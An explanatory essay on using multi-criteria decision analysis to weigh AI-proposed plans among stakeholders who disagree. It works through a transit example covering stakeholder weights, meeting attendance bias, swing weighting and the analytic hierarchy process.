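# Combining stakeholders' conflicting weights when judging plans proposed by AI systems

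## Weighing an AI system's plans for people who disagree

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria, such as cost, safety and fairness, when no option is best on all of them. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the first complete account of it in 1976, and public bodies have since used it for choices as different as nuclear waste sites and local budgets. MCDA is meant to help people decide. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), for years the main British manual, describes it as an aid to thinking that does not take the decision. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its current guidance on appraising public projects, says the same of appraisal as a whole.

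These methods matter for AI because AI systems now propose plans. A model asked how to reorganise a city's buses can return a dozen workable plans and estimate what each would cost, whom it would serve and how much it would pollute. Better models will improve those estimates, but they will not settle whether a cheaper network is worth a longer walk for people who have no car. That requires a judgement about what matters, and the people who live with the plan often disagree. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values, and its definition of alignment includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups.

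### AI systems that propose, people who choose

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposed dividing work between people and separate AI systems, and argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out. People state a goal as a prompt, and generative models, such as large language models, return many different plans. Evaluators independent of the planners compare and criticise these plans and reject most of them. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitors check the results and call for revisions.

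Drexler thought this approach suited jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which draw on many skills over a long time. He was content to leave board games and driving to single agents. The plans have to be legible because one system writes them and another carries them out, and he thought a poorly explained plan was a good candidate for rejection. His broad view has not changed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, a newsletter on AI research, reports that Drexler now treats AI as an ecology of systems and asks what institutions people need to direct it.

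It is less clear how much of the choosing people would do. Drexler wrote of human guidance, but readers who discussed the essay online interpreted this in opposite ways. One assumed that people would weigh in on every decision, and another that an AI model could check the plans against users' preferences. A human or machine evaluator would need to know whose preferences to apply when they conflict, and the essay has no rule for that. Drexler called the use of AI for "human goal alignment" possibly critical and left it for another time.

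The AI Objectives Institute, which wants broad public input into what AI systems aim for, has a plan for making decisions when participants disagree. Its roadmap, by Turan, Collins and colleagues, builds on the Open Agency Architecture, a more formal scheme by the researcher known as davidad. The system would first describe the possible decisions in a form that optimisation software can read. It would then predict the consequences of each one; in the simplest version, a council of experts would make the predictions. Next, it would ask participants which features of the decision they care about and propose a way to measure each feature. For fairness, the suggested measure is the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Each participant would then give a linear weighting, with one number per feature for how much it counts. Finally, an automated form of Nash bargaining, a method for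 finding a compromise, would turn the participants' preferences into a single decision.

This was only a plan, and the existing bargaining code covered only two parties. Turning a named feature into a measure also looks unreliable. A resident who says "fairness" and is thinking of the last bus home will not recognise that concern in an inequality index. The linear weighting is more familiar, as MCDA practitioners have been eliciting such weightings from people for decades.

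### From a performance table to a score

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same from here on. A transit authority asks an AI system for ways to reorganise its bus network and receives three plans. The authority judges them on cost, access for people without cars, and air quality. Three stakeholder groups take part: the city's budget office, a business association, and residents without cars. The evaluation treats the views of each group's members as a single view.

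An MCDA starts from a performance table, which shows how each plan does on each criterion. The entries are in different units: money per year, people within walking distance of a stop, concentrations of a pollutant. To combine them, the analyst converts each entry into a value score on a common scale, which here runs from 0 for the worst of the three plans on that criterion to 100 for the best.

| Plan | Cost | Access without a car | Air quality |
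|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 45 | 55 | 100 |

A high score on cost means the plan is cheap. A score of zero means only that the plan ranks last on that criterion, so Plan A may still run plenty of buses.

An analyst can sometimes rule out a plan from the table alone. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, and the analyst can usually drop the dominated plan. None of the three plans is dominated, because A is best on cost, B on access and C on air quality.

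The value scores already contain some preference. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, illustrates this with a fictional crisis response centre. Raising its capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The curve relating capacity to value records how much the people consulted care about each extra call, which no test of the equipment could measure. The guide therefore takes performance figures from evidence or subject experts and value judgments from stakeholders. An AI system could supply the performance figures, but if it hands over finished scores from 0 to 100, it has also made the value judgments that the guide leaves to stakeholders.

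Some people object to the scoring itself. Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, mentions a case in which participants did not accept that a single phrase or number could describe a strategy's effect on things that can't be counted. In the transit example, all three groups accept the same value scores and disagree only about the weights.

A criterion weight says how much a criterion counts for one group, and each group's weights sum to 1. The standard way to combine weights and scores is the additive formula:

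V(plan) = sum over all criteria of (criterion weight × value score)

The budget office gives cost a weight of 0.7, access 0.1 and air quality 0.2. Its total for Plan C is 0.7 × 45 + 0.1 × 55 + 0.2 × 100 = 31.5 + 5.5 + 20 = 57. Repeating this calculation for every group and every plan gives nine scores.

| Group | Weights (cost, access, air quality) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
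| Budget office | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 80 | 10 | 57 |
| Business association | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 65 | 20 | 63.5 |
| Residents without cars | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 15 | 80 | 58.5 |

The budget office and the business association both rank Plan A first, though the association does so by only 1.5 points. The residents rank Plan B first. Every group ranks Plan C second.

The weights work as rates of exchange. For the budget office, one point on cost is worth seven points on access, and for the residents, one point on access is worth eight on cost. The method is therefore compensatory, meaning a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Plan A, for example, scores 80 with the budget office despite a zero on access. The Department for Communities and Local Government accepts such trade-offs for most public decisions, but says they may be unacceptable where ethical issues are central.

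Small changes in the weights can change which option wins. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives an example with four options and four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, the leading option beats the runner-up by 85 to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent and the same value scores, the runner-up wins by 83 to 82.5.

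The additive formula also assumes that a group's trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on how a plan does on a third, a condition known as mutual preferential independence. The Government Analysis Function tells practitioners to listen for a stakeholder who answers "it depends". If the residents cared about cleaner air along the bus routes only when the buses stopped near their homes, no fixed weight on air quality would represent their preferences.

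The totals are on an interval scale, so readers can compare the differences between them but not their ratios. The residents' totals of 80 for Plan B and 15 for Plan A do not mean that B is five times as good. The nine scores also do not show that any of the plans is better than leaving the buses as they are. The Department for Communities and Local Government names this as a limit of the whole approach, since the best option in the table can still do more harm than good.

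Britain's Government Analysis Function keeps cost out of the criteria and compares it with total benefit at the end, which protects the cost estimates and keeps the result consistent with cost-benefit analysis. Cost is a criterion in this example because its weight is one of the things the three groups disagree about. Under the 2024 rules, British officials may use MCDA to narrow a long list of public spending options but must switch to cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

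### Combining criteria and combining groups

Each of the nine scores combines criteria from one group's point of view, and none combines the groups. The two operations are easy to confuse because both turn several numbers into one and both can use weights. But the 0.8 that the residents put on access is their own opinion about buses, while a group weight is somebody's decision about how much a stakeholder group, such as the residents, counts relative to the others.

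*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes value aggregation from choice aggregation. Value aggregation takes a list of values and returns one overall value. Choice aggregation takes several people's rankings and returns the chosen option or options. Value aggregation must not lower an option's overall value when the option improves on one count and everything else stays the same. Baum and Slavkovik see no standard set of requirements for choice aggregation, but they find it particularly defensible to require that an option win if everyone ranks it first.

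Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post with the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Counting the considerations in favour of each option supports leaving the post up, by two to one. Judging each option only by its most decisive consideration produces a tie, with both options coming out badly. The rule for combining considerations therefore matters even when only one person is consulted, and consulting more people means choosing a further rule as well. They use this to argue that an AI developer cannot avoid moral judgement by collecting the public's preferences. In their view, doing so only moves the judgement, often to a place where it is harder to see.

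Ordinary MCDA practice can hide it too. In the procedure the UK government recommends, stakeholders meet in a workshop, a facilitator seeks a consensus on the weights, and any remaining differences are recorded for later checks. The formula then uses a single set of weights. The participants have already combined their views through discussion, and the final table does not show who gave way to whom. If the transit authority worked like this, the residents' 0.8 might never be written down.

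The alternative is to keep the groups' evaluations separate for as long as possible. Danielson describes an MCDA session on genetically modified crops in which a mixed panel appraised the options without trying to agree on the best one. The session showed why farmers, consumers and environmentalists favoured different options and where they might compromise. That is useful before a decision, but a transit authority must eventually choose one network to run.

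### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examined proposals for AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of society. He objected that society has many combined views rather than one, and that which one a system ends up with depends on three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what they are) and aggregation (how to combine them).

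Many of his illustrations come from self-driving cars. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them, and not to people outside who breathe the air. A study he cites found that programming alone could change energy efficiency per mile by 13 per cent. To show how the method of measuring values can affect the result, he imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns by watching her will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy, and either method could be said to reveal her true view. Combining people's values gets hard when they hold values they refuse to trade. One person would forbid excessive pollution outright, and another would forbid any limit on how people drive. Capping the strength of both views makes a compromise possible but misrepresents what each person believes.

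The transit authority has already made some of these decisions. It settled standing, or whose views count, by inviting three groups. This left bus drivers, commuters from neighbouring towns and the children who will ride the network in ten years out of the table. It settled measurement when it chose how to ask each group for its weights. It has not yet decided on aggregation, or how to combine those weights. Each of these decisions also gives people who want a particular result a chance to manipulate the outcome. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a later paper by Baum, discusses this problem.

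Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out" by having the system pick the stakeholders, estimate their views and choose a fair rule. A procedure for collective choice can revise its own rules, but only by a vote or a calculation that already includes some people and counts them in some way. He gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

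## Deciding whose weights count

If the transit authority counts its three stakeholder groups equally, the simplest way to combine their totals is to average them. Plan C, every group's second choice, then wins with 59.7 points, against 53.3 for Plan A and 36.7 for Plan B.

This result depends on the list of groups. If the authority doesn't invite the residents without cars, A beats C by 72.5 to 60.25. If it includes them but counts the budget office as two bodies with identical weights, such as a treasury and an audit unit, A wins by 60 to 59. A wins by the same score if the authority merges the business association and the residents into one "community" group and averages their weights, because the budget office then counts for half of the total.

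| Groups on the list | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, counted equally | 53.3 | 36.7 | 59.7 |
| Residents left out | 72.5 | 15 | 60.25 |
| Budget office counted twice | 60 | 30 | 59 |
| Business association and residents merged | 60 | 30 | 59 |

Each group's opinion of the plans is the same in every row. C leads A by 19 points when the three groups' totals are added. The budget office prefers A by 23 points, so counting it twice puts A ahead by 4. Counting the business association twice instead would leave C ahead, because the association prefers A by only 1.5 points.

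Choosing which groups to list also sets their weights. Leaving a group out gives it a weight of zero, and listing it twice doubles its weight relative to the others. If the other two groups share the remaining weight equally, A wins when the residents' group weight is below about 0.22, C wins between there and 0.68, and B wins above 0.68.

### How groups drop off the list

Freeman, a founder of stakeholder theory, defined stakeholders as those who can affect a decision or are affected by it. *Toward inclusive decision making* (Huang, 2025) adopts this definition in a proposal for bringing large numbers of people into MCDA. Those who can affect a decision, such as a business association with paid staff, usually make themselves known, but the authority has to find those who are only affected.

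Deciding whose weights count is harder when an AI system proposes the plans, because who is affected depends on what it proposes. If one plan cancels a route into the next town, commuters there become stakeholders, even though nobody thought of them when the invitations went out. The authority would do well to check its list of stakeholders again once the plans arrive, asking who would lose a stop and who would pay under each plan.

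Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* that AI governance normally leaves some people out, since regulators, academics and companies all rely on a small set of experts. They instead asked members of the public to read short stories about harms from AI in the news media and propose who should do what about them. A second group ranked the proposals. The researchers still did a good deal of filtering. One of them replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms with others that seemed more open to policy, and the team removed proposals that could not become policy, such as families stepping in to help an addicted relative.

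Other people are counted only as part of a larger group. Brussels developed its Good Move traffic plan over several years with experts, non-governmental organisations and municipal officials. Huang argues that the authorities treated the general public as one bloc and gave ordinary residents few chances to shape the plan. Protests later forced the authorities to halt or weaken parts of it. A plan to reduce traffic might have met protests however it was developed, but one community leader said that residents disputed the method.

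Huang's remedy starts with a short survey in which many people rank a few criteria. An algorithm then groups people with similar rankings into clusters, and each cluster sends a representative to the detailed evaluation, so that minority views are not lost through averaging. This is better than picking one resident to speak for a city. But the analyst may choose the number of clusters, and if each cluster counts equally, that choice also sets the group weights. For example, dividing the residents without cars into three clusters would give them three votes instead of one.

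Young children and people not yet born cannot answer a survey or send a representative, so somebody else has to supply their criterion weights. A parent speaking for the riders of 2050 might put most of the weight on air quality, while a finance officer might put it on cost because those riders will inherit the debt. Adding the parent's weights as a fourth group would leave Plan C in the lead. If the finance officer's weights were added instead, and they matched the budget office's, Plan A would win by 60 to 59, as it does when the budget office counts twice.

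### Who turns up to public meetings

An authority could hold an open meeting instead of choosing the groups itself, but then the result depends on who comes. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, studied planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston. Massachusetts requires detailed minutes of such meetings, which most towns in the area take to include speakers' names and addresses. The researchers coded comments made between 2015 and 2017 on proposals to build more than one home. They found 3,123 speakers and matched 2,580 of them to the state's voter file.

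Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, did something similar on a much larger scale, using AI to transcribe more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities and matching over 100,000 speaker records to voter files. In both studies, the speakers were older than other registered voters and more likely to be men.

| | Boston area: speakers | Boston area: others | California: speakers | California: others |
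|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| White, non-Hispanic | not measured | not measured | 62% | 46% |
| Homeowners | 78% (one town) | 61% (one town) | 74% | 70% |

The Boston speakers also held different views from their neighbours. Of their comments, 63 per cent opposed the proposed housing and about 15 per cent supported it. In a 2010 referendum, 56 per cent of voters in the same towns voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes. The comparison is imperfect, since a person can support the law and still object to the building next door, but the gap is large. In Cambridge, 80 per cent of voters backed the law, while 40 per cent of the comments at meetings supported new housing.

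Einstein and colleagues explain this by how gains and losses are spread. A new building places visible burdens on a few neighbours, while cheaper housing benefits many people slightly. The state also requires towns to mail notice of each hearing to owners of nearby land, but not to renters. Many people who would live in the new homes still live somewhere else. Age did not predict which side a speaker took, so a board that balanced the ages in the room would probably still have heard mostly opponents.

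Bus networks create the same imbalance, because cancelling a route hurts identifiable people, while running buses more often helps many people a little. *AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026), a simulation study of transit planning, describes the hearings that Boston's transit agency held in 2022 on redesigning its bus network. Elected officials spoke first. Residents then had a few minutes each, and most asked the agency to keep their own route.

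Making attendance easier does not reliably fix the skew. In California, 96 of the cities let people comment live by video or telephone during the pandemic, and 61 of these later stopped, at different times. Martin and Venugopal compared cities that had stopped with cities that had not yet done so. They estimate that ending remote comment cut the number of speakers by about 1.8 per meeting, from a base of 16, but they cannot rule out no change. The mix of speakers did not clearly change either.

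That average combines opposite changes in different cities. Ending remote comment lowered speakers' average age by 3.6 years where they had tended to be older and raised it by 5.9 years where they had tended to be younger, though the evidence for the increase is weaker. Remote access may help whoever finds it hard to attend in person, who could be frail people in one city and parents of young children in another.

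Regular speakers have a further advantage. In the Californian data, the 27 per cent of speakers who appeared more than once made 62 per cent of all appearances. An authority that judges opinion by counting comments gives these people extra weight without deciding to. Both studies compare speakers with registered voters, so they leave out children and non-citizens, some of whom depend on buses.

### Being heard and having power

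People can attend every meeting and still have no influence. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give to citizens. She drew her examples from American programmes for urban renewal and against poverty. Her ladder has eight rungs:

- **Manipulation and therapy** are not participation at all. Officials use the meetings to win support or to "cure" the people who attend.
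- **Informing, consultation and placation** are what Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens hear about plans, give opinions or sit on advisory boards, and officials keep the right to decide.
- **Partnership, delegated power and citizen control** give citizens real power, from a right to negotiate up to full management.

In Arnstein's terms, an authority that collects the residents' criterion weights and then decides as it likes is consulting them. Arnstein's example of placation was officials putting a few hand-picked poor people on a board where the majority could always outvote them. An authority can easily do the same in an MCDA by giving the residents a group weight of 0.1, so that their opinions appear in every table but Plan A still wins. To reach partnership, the authority would have to negotiate the group weights with the residents, and probably the list of groups too.

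Arnstein also described surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds for small children. Most of them did not know what else they could ask for, and she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. People who see an AI system's plans only after officials have narrowed them to three are in a similar position, because they can weigh cost against access only in the combinations those three plans offer.

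She warned against taking her own categories too literally, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are uniform groups. The same caution applies to "residents without cars", a group that includes students, pensioners and people who cannot afford to drive.

### What group weights could rest on

An authority that chooses group weights openly needs to justify them. Giving every group equal weight is the easiest rule to explain, and it works well when each group represents a distinct interest. But as the first table shows, anyone who can split or merge groups can change the result. Equal group weights also give a member of a small group more influence than a member of a large one.

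Weighting groups by headcount removes the problem of splitting. If the budget office split in two, the halves would divide its headcount, and their combined weight would stay the same. Merging would also make no difference, as long as the merged group's criterion weights were an average across its members. But the authority would have to decide whom to count. The budget office has a small staff, but it may claim to speak for every taxpayer, including the residents without cars. If the authority counts staff, the residents' weight could easily pass 0.68, and Plan B would win. If it counts taxpayers, the residents' weight could fall below 0.22, and Plan A would win.

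Some proposals for evaluating AI systems don't settle how much each group's opinion should count. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) combines several groups' weights for different measures of an AI model's performance. Its formula multiplies each group's weights by a number for the group's importance, adds up the results and can divide by the sum of those numbers. The paper suggests both population size and institutional priority as measures of importance, although they could give opposite answers. It claims that no group can dominate unless its number gives it more authority. This is true only of the groups as listed, because a budget office listed twice, with the same number each time, gets double the influence.

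Headcount also lets a large group with little at stake outvote a small one with a great deal at stake. Weighting by stake is meant to prevent this. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) presents it as an extension of the all-affected principle, the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The extended version gives more say to people who are more affected, such as a resident who would lose the only way to reach work.

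The same paper acknowledges that stakes are hard to measure. Money is a poor measure of lost dignity or irreversible harm, people may exaggerate what they stand to lose, and the stakes can depend on the decision itself. The paper recommends testing whether the result holds under other plausible measures of the stakes. It also suggests ruling out plans that violate protected rights before combining preferences. A transit authority could do the same for children and future riders, for example by setting a limit on pollution. It would then not have to guess their criterion weights, though it would still have to justify the limit.

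Expertise is a weaker basis for giving a group more weight. The performance table already includes what engineers know, such as how many homes lie within walking distance of a stop, so an authority that also gives engineers a larger group weight counts their expertise twice. Residents also have expertise, such as knowing which stops are unusable in snow, and the authority should ask for it when it estimates access.

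A legal mandate is a good reason to let the transit authority make the final decision, as the formal authorities do in Huang's procedure after seeing the evaluations by the groups' representatives. But a mandate is a poor reason to give the budget office a larger group weight. If the budget office belongs to the public body that makes the final decision, that body already has more influence than any other participant. A legal spending limit can also constrain the plans, like a protected right.

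In the bus example, the choice between weighting equally and weighting by stake may not matter much. Equal weighting gives the residents a share of 0.33. Weighting by stake would probably give them more, but C would still win unless their share went above 0.68. The authority could therefore adopt C without choosing between the two methods, provided it could defend a share between 0.33 and 0.68.

### A formula that contains the judgement

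Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a score for how seriously an AI system threatens democratic institutions. Seven groups give their opinions on which risks matter most, and a formula calculates how much each group counts. For group k it first computes

u = α × log p + β × expertise + γ × impact

The term log p measures how well the group's view fits the parameters of a statistical model of past incidents. The other two terms increase with the group's technical knowledge and exposure to harm. Sahoo and Chhawacharia set α at 1 for every group, β between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ between 0.8 and 2.0, with the highest values for affected communities. A softmax step then raises e to the power of each group's u and divides each result by the total for all seven groups, so that the group weights add up to 1.

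The ranges for β and γ determine how much being harmed counts relative to knowing about the technology. If expertise and impact run from 0 to 1 and the first term is equal for everyone, a community with full impact and no expertise, at γ = 2.0, counts 1.65 times as much as a group of experts with full expertise and no impact, at β = 1.5. If the same scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the community counts about 148 times as much, leaving the experts with almost no weight, because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights.

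The first term is also questionable because it appears to give less weight to any group whose view departs from the fitted model, and a community that previous records overlooked might be such a group.

The choice of groups also affects the result. Technical experts and academic researchers are listed separately, so technical knowledge is represented twice. The list of seven groups also differs between the main text and the appendix, which replaces international partners with regulatory bodies.

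Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that the score is political, but argue that an explicit formula at least lets people contest the choices in it. This is a fair defence, because a resident can object to a published γ more easily than to an official's unstated impression. They also concede that their method for identifying legitimate community representatives is unclear. If the groups cannot reconcile their views, the framework replaces the weighted result with the most protective assessment from the communities directly affected.

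### Simulating different meetings

Cho and Wu simulated a consultation to test how much attendance changes the plan that an authority ends up with, since no agency can hold the same consultation repeatedly with different people in the room. They created 64 personas with different incomes, ages, home districts, ways of commuting and preferences, and drew meetings of eight from them. Eight attendance profiles determined who was more likely to come. One aimed for a representative mix. The others favoured affluent older people, car owners, disadvantaged groups, residents dependent on transit, retired homeowners, downtown professionals or regular participants in civic life.

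They ran every profile with the same ten random seeds on two standard test networks, Mandl (15 nodes) and Mumford0 (30 nodes). Travel demand stayed fixed. Each run began with a published set of bus routes, which a language model planner revised over up to eight rounds. In each round, personas also played by a language model criticised the current plan and voted on it, and the planner responded.

In one set of runs, a plan also had to receive an average vote of at least 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, leave no more than 20 per cent of travel demand unserved, and keep differences in cost and service between social groups within limits. If no plan met all these thresholds, the system returned the one that came closest.

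Attendance had no statistically significant effect on the aggregate results for either network. On Mandl, typical results for passenger cost, operator cost and direct trips varied by less than 3 per cent across the profiles. The representative meetings tended to produce smaller differences in passenger cost between social groups, and fewer very bad outcomes on Mandl, but this tendency was not significant either. The correlation between the skew of a meeting's incomes and the inequality of its plan was only 0.11.

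The thresholds worked on the Mandl network, where at least 90 per cent of runs produced an acceptable plan under every profile and the differences between profiles narrowed. They did not work on Mumford0, where only 20 to 50 per cent of runs succeeded, depending on the profile, and the differences did not narrow. Cho and Wu conclude that planners must set thresholds separately for each network.

In the control runs, which are the closest to an ordinary multi-criteria decision analysis, the personas did not discuss anything. A formula combined their preferences into weights and chose the best plan from a fixed catalogue, which was the same plan for all eight profiles. But in the bus example, leaving out the residents changes the winner. Whether it matters who attends seems to depend on how much the people and the plans differ, so a result from one catalogue is weak evidence about another.

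Cho and Wu think that good procedures can make up for much of the bias in attendance, and they suggest simulating representative participants as a safeguard when an agency cannot get a balanced meeting. They describe their system as a tool for testing sensitivity, not a copy of real meetings. For several reasons, the system cannot show that excluding real people is harmless.

The simplest explanation is that ten runs per profile could easily miss a moderate effect. The experiment also never excluded anyone outright, because every persona had some chance of attending under every profile. A single language model, GPT-4.1-mini, simulated all the participants, and Cho and Wu cite research finding that instructions to adopt a demographic identity have weak or unstable effects on such models. If a simulated pensioner and a simulated executive react in much the same way, swapping one for the other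 will change little, even if real people in those positions would have reacted differently.

Real participants also bring information that the organisers lack. In the simulation, the researchers wrote the personas and fixed the travel demand in advance, so nobody could tell them about, for example, a night shift that ends after the last bus. They had also chosen which social groups to check for unfair treatment. A city that leaves people out of its consultation may also leave them out of its data and fairness checks.

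## Getting criterion weights from people

The bus example has so far taken the criterion weights as given. Nobody at the business association starts with the figure 0.5 for cost in mind. An analyst has to get it by asking questions, which practitioners call elicitation, and different questions can produce different figures. A different figure could easily change which plan the association prefers, because it favors Plan A over Plan C by only 1.5 points.

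### Swing weighting

Most advocates of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) use swing weighting, according to the Department for Communities and Local Government. In this method, people judge how much they would value moving each criterion from its worst level to its best.

The analyst first asks the association to imagine a bus network that is as bad as the worst of the three plans on every criterion. It costs as much as Plan B, serves people without cars as poorly as Plan A, and leaves the air as dirty as Plan B. The association may improve one criterion to the best level in the table, and it chooses to cut the cost to that of Plan A. This swing gets 100 points and becomes the standard for scoring the others.

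The association then rates the remaining swings against that standard. Cleaning the air from Plan B's level to Plan C's seems worth 60 per cent as much as the saving, so it gets 60 points. Improving access from Plan A's level to Plan B's gets 40. The analyst normalises the points by dividing each by the total of 200, so that the weights sum to 1.

| Criterion | Swing | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
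| Cost | from Plan B's level to Plan A's | 100 | 0.5 |
| Air quality | from Plan B's level to Plan C's | 60 | 0.3 |
| Access without a car | from Plan A's level to Plan B's | 40 | 0.2 |

The association can check these points by comparing two imaginary networks. One has the lowest cost but the worst air and access, and the other has the highest cost but the best air and access. Since 60 and 40 add up to 100, the association should be equally happy with both. If it clearly prefers one, the points are wrong and it should revise them.

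The British manual suggests a way for a group to agree on its points. Members each write down a rating without discussing it, then show their ratings to each other. Those with the highest and lowest ratings explain them, everyone discusses the matter, and a smaller group settles the figure. According to the manual, this smaller group would probably be the decision maker's representatives or the participants with the broadest view, often the most senior. A business association has senior members who could do this, but residents without cars don't, so the authority would need another way to settle the residents' figure.

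### Why a weight needs a range

A criterion weight only makes sense for a specific range of values. The manual gives the example of someone who cares a lot about price and has narrowed the choice to five cars. If the prices differ by only £200, price should get a low weight, because the cheapest car saves hardly anything. If they differ by £2,000, price should usually get a higher weight. Similarly, safety can get less weight than maintenance costs when all the options are about equally safe.

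The manual also follows an invented family choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist already toasts evenly. The family gives 15 points out of 100 to evenness and 30 to a £12 difference in price. The father remains uneasy, as many people probably would, because it feels wrong to give a low number to something that matters.

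In the bus example, suppose that Plan B costs 10 million a year more than Plan A, and that a cheaper supplier of buses then halves every difference in cost between the plans. The value scores on cost stay at 100, 0 and 45, because the analyst always rescales the range of costs to run from 0 to 100. But the swing is now 5 million. If every million counts the same to the association, the swing should get 50 points instead of 100. The weights become 0.33 for cost, 0.40 for air quality and 0.27 for access, and Plan C beats Plan A by 69.7 to 53.3. An analyst who kept the old weights would still report that the association prefers Plan A.

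This makes a general statement such as "cost counts for half" useless as an instruction to an analyst or an AI system. It also means the authority should have its plans, or at least the best and worst levels it expects on each criterion, before it asks anyone for weights.

### The analytic hierarchy process

The main alternative to swing weighting is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which derives weights from judgements of how many times more important one item is than another. Saaty (1977) set out its mathematics in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*. For each pair of criteria, the analyst asks which is more important and by how much. People can answer in words, which the analyst converts to numbers: 1 for equally important, 3 for moderately more important, 5 for strongly, 7 for very strongly and 9, the top of the scale, for overwhelmingly. The even numbers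 stand for judgements in between. The association's swing points imply that cost is 1.67 times as important as air quality and 2.5 times as important as access, and that air quality is 1.5 times as important as access. People who think in whole numbers might round these up to 2, 3 and 2. The analyst enters the answers in a matrix, where each cell shows how many times more important the row's criterion is than the column's.

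| | Cost | Air quality | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Air quality | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Access | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The diagonal holds only ones, because each criterion is as important as itself. The cells below the diagonal are reciprocals of those above it, so if cost is twice as important as air quality, air quality is half as important as cost. A person therefore makes three judgements for three criteria, and n(n − 1)/2 for n criteria.

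To turn the matrix into weights, take the row for cost. If the answers are right, the weight of cost equals 1 times itself, 2 times the weight of air quality, and 3 times the weight of access. The row thus holds three estimates of the same weight, and together they should come to three times that weight. The same goes for the other rows. In symbols, the matrix A and the list of weights w satisfy

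A × w = n × w

where n is the number of criteria. Real answers rarely fit together this neatly. Here, cost is twice as important as air quality and air quality is twice as important as access, so cost ought to be four times as important as access, but the association said three. No weights can match all three answers. There is still exactly one list of positive weights, summing to 1, that the matrix multiplies by a single number. Mathematicians call this list the principal eigenvector and the number the largest eigenvalue, λmax.

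Software normally finds the eigenvector, but for three criteria a shortcut gives the same result. The analyst multiplies the numbers in each row, takes the cube root of each product, and divides each root by the sum of the three. The roots are 1.817 for cost, 1 for air quality and 0.550 for access, which gives weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Rounding three answers up to whole numbers has widened Plan A's lead over Plan C from 1.5 points to almost 6.

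The gap between λmax and n shows how far the answers contradict each other. Multiplying the first row by the weights gives 0.54 + 2 × 0.297 + 3 × 0.163, or about 1.624, which is 3.009 times the weight of cost. So λmax is 3.009, and Saaty's consistency index is

(λmax − n) / (n − 1) = 0.009 / 2 ≈ 0.005

The consistency ratio is this index divided by its average for randomly filled matrices, which is a little over 0.5 for three criteria. The association's ratio is therefore about 0.01. The usual rule of thumb is that a ratio of up to 0.10 is acceptable.

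The consistency ratio can reveal contradictions that the weights don't show. Suppose the association called cost twice as important as air quality, air quality twice as important as access, and access twice as important as cost. The eigenvector would give each criterion a weight of one third, the same as for a group that cared about all three equally. But the consistency ratio would be above 0.4, so the analyst would know to ask again. A low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with one another. Saaty warned that improving consistency does not bring the answer any closer to the truth.

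The scale itself causes some inconsistency. Someone who rates the first criterion 3 against the second, and the second 5 against the third, would have to rate the first 15 against the third to be consistent, but the scale stops at 9. Critics cited by the Department for Communities and Local Government also see no theoretical reason why "strongly more important" should mean five times as important. Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, defended the scale with research on how people perceive differences in physical stimuli. For contrasts greater than 9, he proposed sorting the items into clusters, comparing items within each cluster, and linking the clusters through a shared item.

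### Importance in the abstract

A more serious objection is that an analyst using AHP asks how much more important cost is than air quality, often before anyone has set the scales for measuring them. The association could give the same answer whether the plans differed in cost by 5 million or 50 million, and the value scores would run from 0 to 100 in both cases. An analyst who multiplies these scores by AHP weights is therefore treating statements about importance as statements about swings.

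Defenders of AHP reply that the questions are less abstract than this suggests. In Saaty's example, a family choosing among three houses compares criteria such as size and financing by how much they matter to its satisfaction with a house. He notes that the importance of criteria varies from one decision to the next. In *The Analytic Hierarchy and Analytic Network Processes*, he adds that people derive priorities only after they know which elements they are measuring.

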